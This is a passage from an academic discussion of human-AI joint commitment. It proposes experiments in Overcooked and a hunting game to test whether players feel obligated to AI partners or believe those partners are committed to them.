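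A player who thinks the agent is only after reward should expect it to go for the coin. A player who thinks the agent also understands them should expect the same, since it could know exactly what they want and still leave. Only a player who thinks it is committed has a special reason to put down the onion and rely on the agent.

Habit could produce the same choice, because the agent may have stood at that pot all game. To rule this out, researchers would need a comparison group that sees the agent do the same work without any agreement. Persistence can also come from a commitment to oneself, so a partner who keeps working alongside others is not necessarily doing it for them. *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how the presence of others changes the strength, goal and timing of people's commitments, including those they make only to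 themselves.

Protest would be stronger evidence of joint intention. Tang and colleagues describe experiments in which toddlers as young as 18 months tried to bring back an adult who had stopped partway through a joint task, while chimpanzees raised by people carried on alone. The contrast may be less sharp than this suggests, since *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (2025) concerns possible attempts of this kind by bonobos and chimpanzees. It also mentions a debate about whether such behaviour can reveal a mental state.

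With an AI partner, researchers would also have to rule out ordinary frustration, because people get angry even at machines they don't see as partners. On Gilbert's account, a partner who asks to stop and gets the other's agreement hasn't broken the commitment. Researchers could therefore compare an agent that leaves without notice with one that asks and waits for permission, in a game where the team loses the same number of points either way. Players who care only about the score should be equally annoyed by both, while those who see a commitment should object mainly to the agent that didn't ask. Adding an agent that announces its departure without asking would test whether players merely appreciate the warning.

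Researchers could also tempt the player to leave. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* distinguishes the feeling of obligation from the process by which partners establish, maintain and dissolve a commitment. People who feel bound to a partner would be expected to mark the end of the commitment in some way. In Overcooked, the player could get a private bonus for walking away and have a button that signals "I'm leaving" but takes two seconds to use. The player should know that the agent can't respond to the signal, because otherwise pressing the button may just be good tactics. Someone who still gives up two seconds to press it is acting as if they owe the agent a warning, though they might only be polite by habit. A comparison with players who had made no agreement would help distinguish these explanations.

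Turning down the bonus would be harder to interpret. A player might stay with an agent because they like doing things together, without feeling that they have to. *Human adults prefer to cooperate even when it is costly* (2022) concludes from five experiments that people prefer acting jointly even when the costs outweigh the benefits.

Even if a player feels obligated to an agent, that would not show that the player thinks the agent is committed in return. In *The Sense of Commitment*, Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016) propose a framework for studying what leads people to sense an implicit commitment and act on it. They look for the minimal features of a situation that can produce this feeling. If such features are enough, a player could feel bound to a program while knowing that the program isn't bound to them. The paper does not test this framework with machines.

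Psychologists have measured commitment to a partner with a task that becomes more and more tiring. Participants press a key at an increasing speed to collect coins, and they earn more for their partner the longer they continue, but they can quit at any time. If the partner is an AI, participants might reasonably quit early because a program has no use for money. Giving the earnings to the team would avoid this problem, but participants would then also be working for themselves.

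The hunting game would suit these tests particularly well, because one of its agents does represent a "we". People could hunt several prey with an Imagined We hunter in some rounds and a reward-sharing hunter in others, without knowing which was which. The researchers would make each hunter abandon the chase at the same point. If players had relied on both equally and protested equally when each left, their beliefs about commitment would have little to do with how the partner works. If they protested mainly when the Imagined We hunter left, they would have noticed a real difference between the hunters, though they would still be wrong to think it owed them an explanation.
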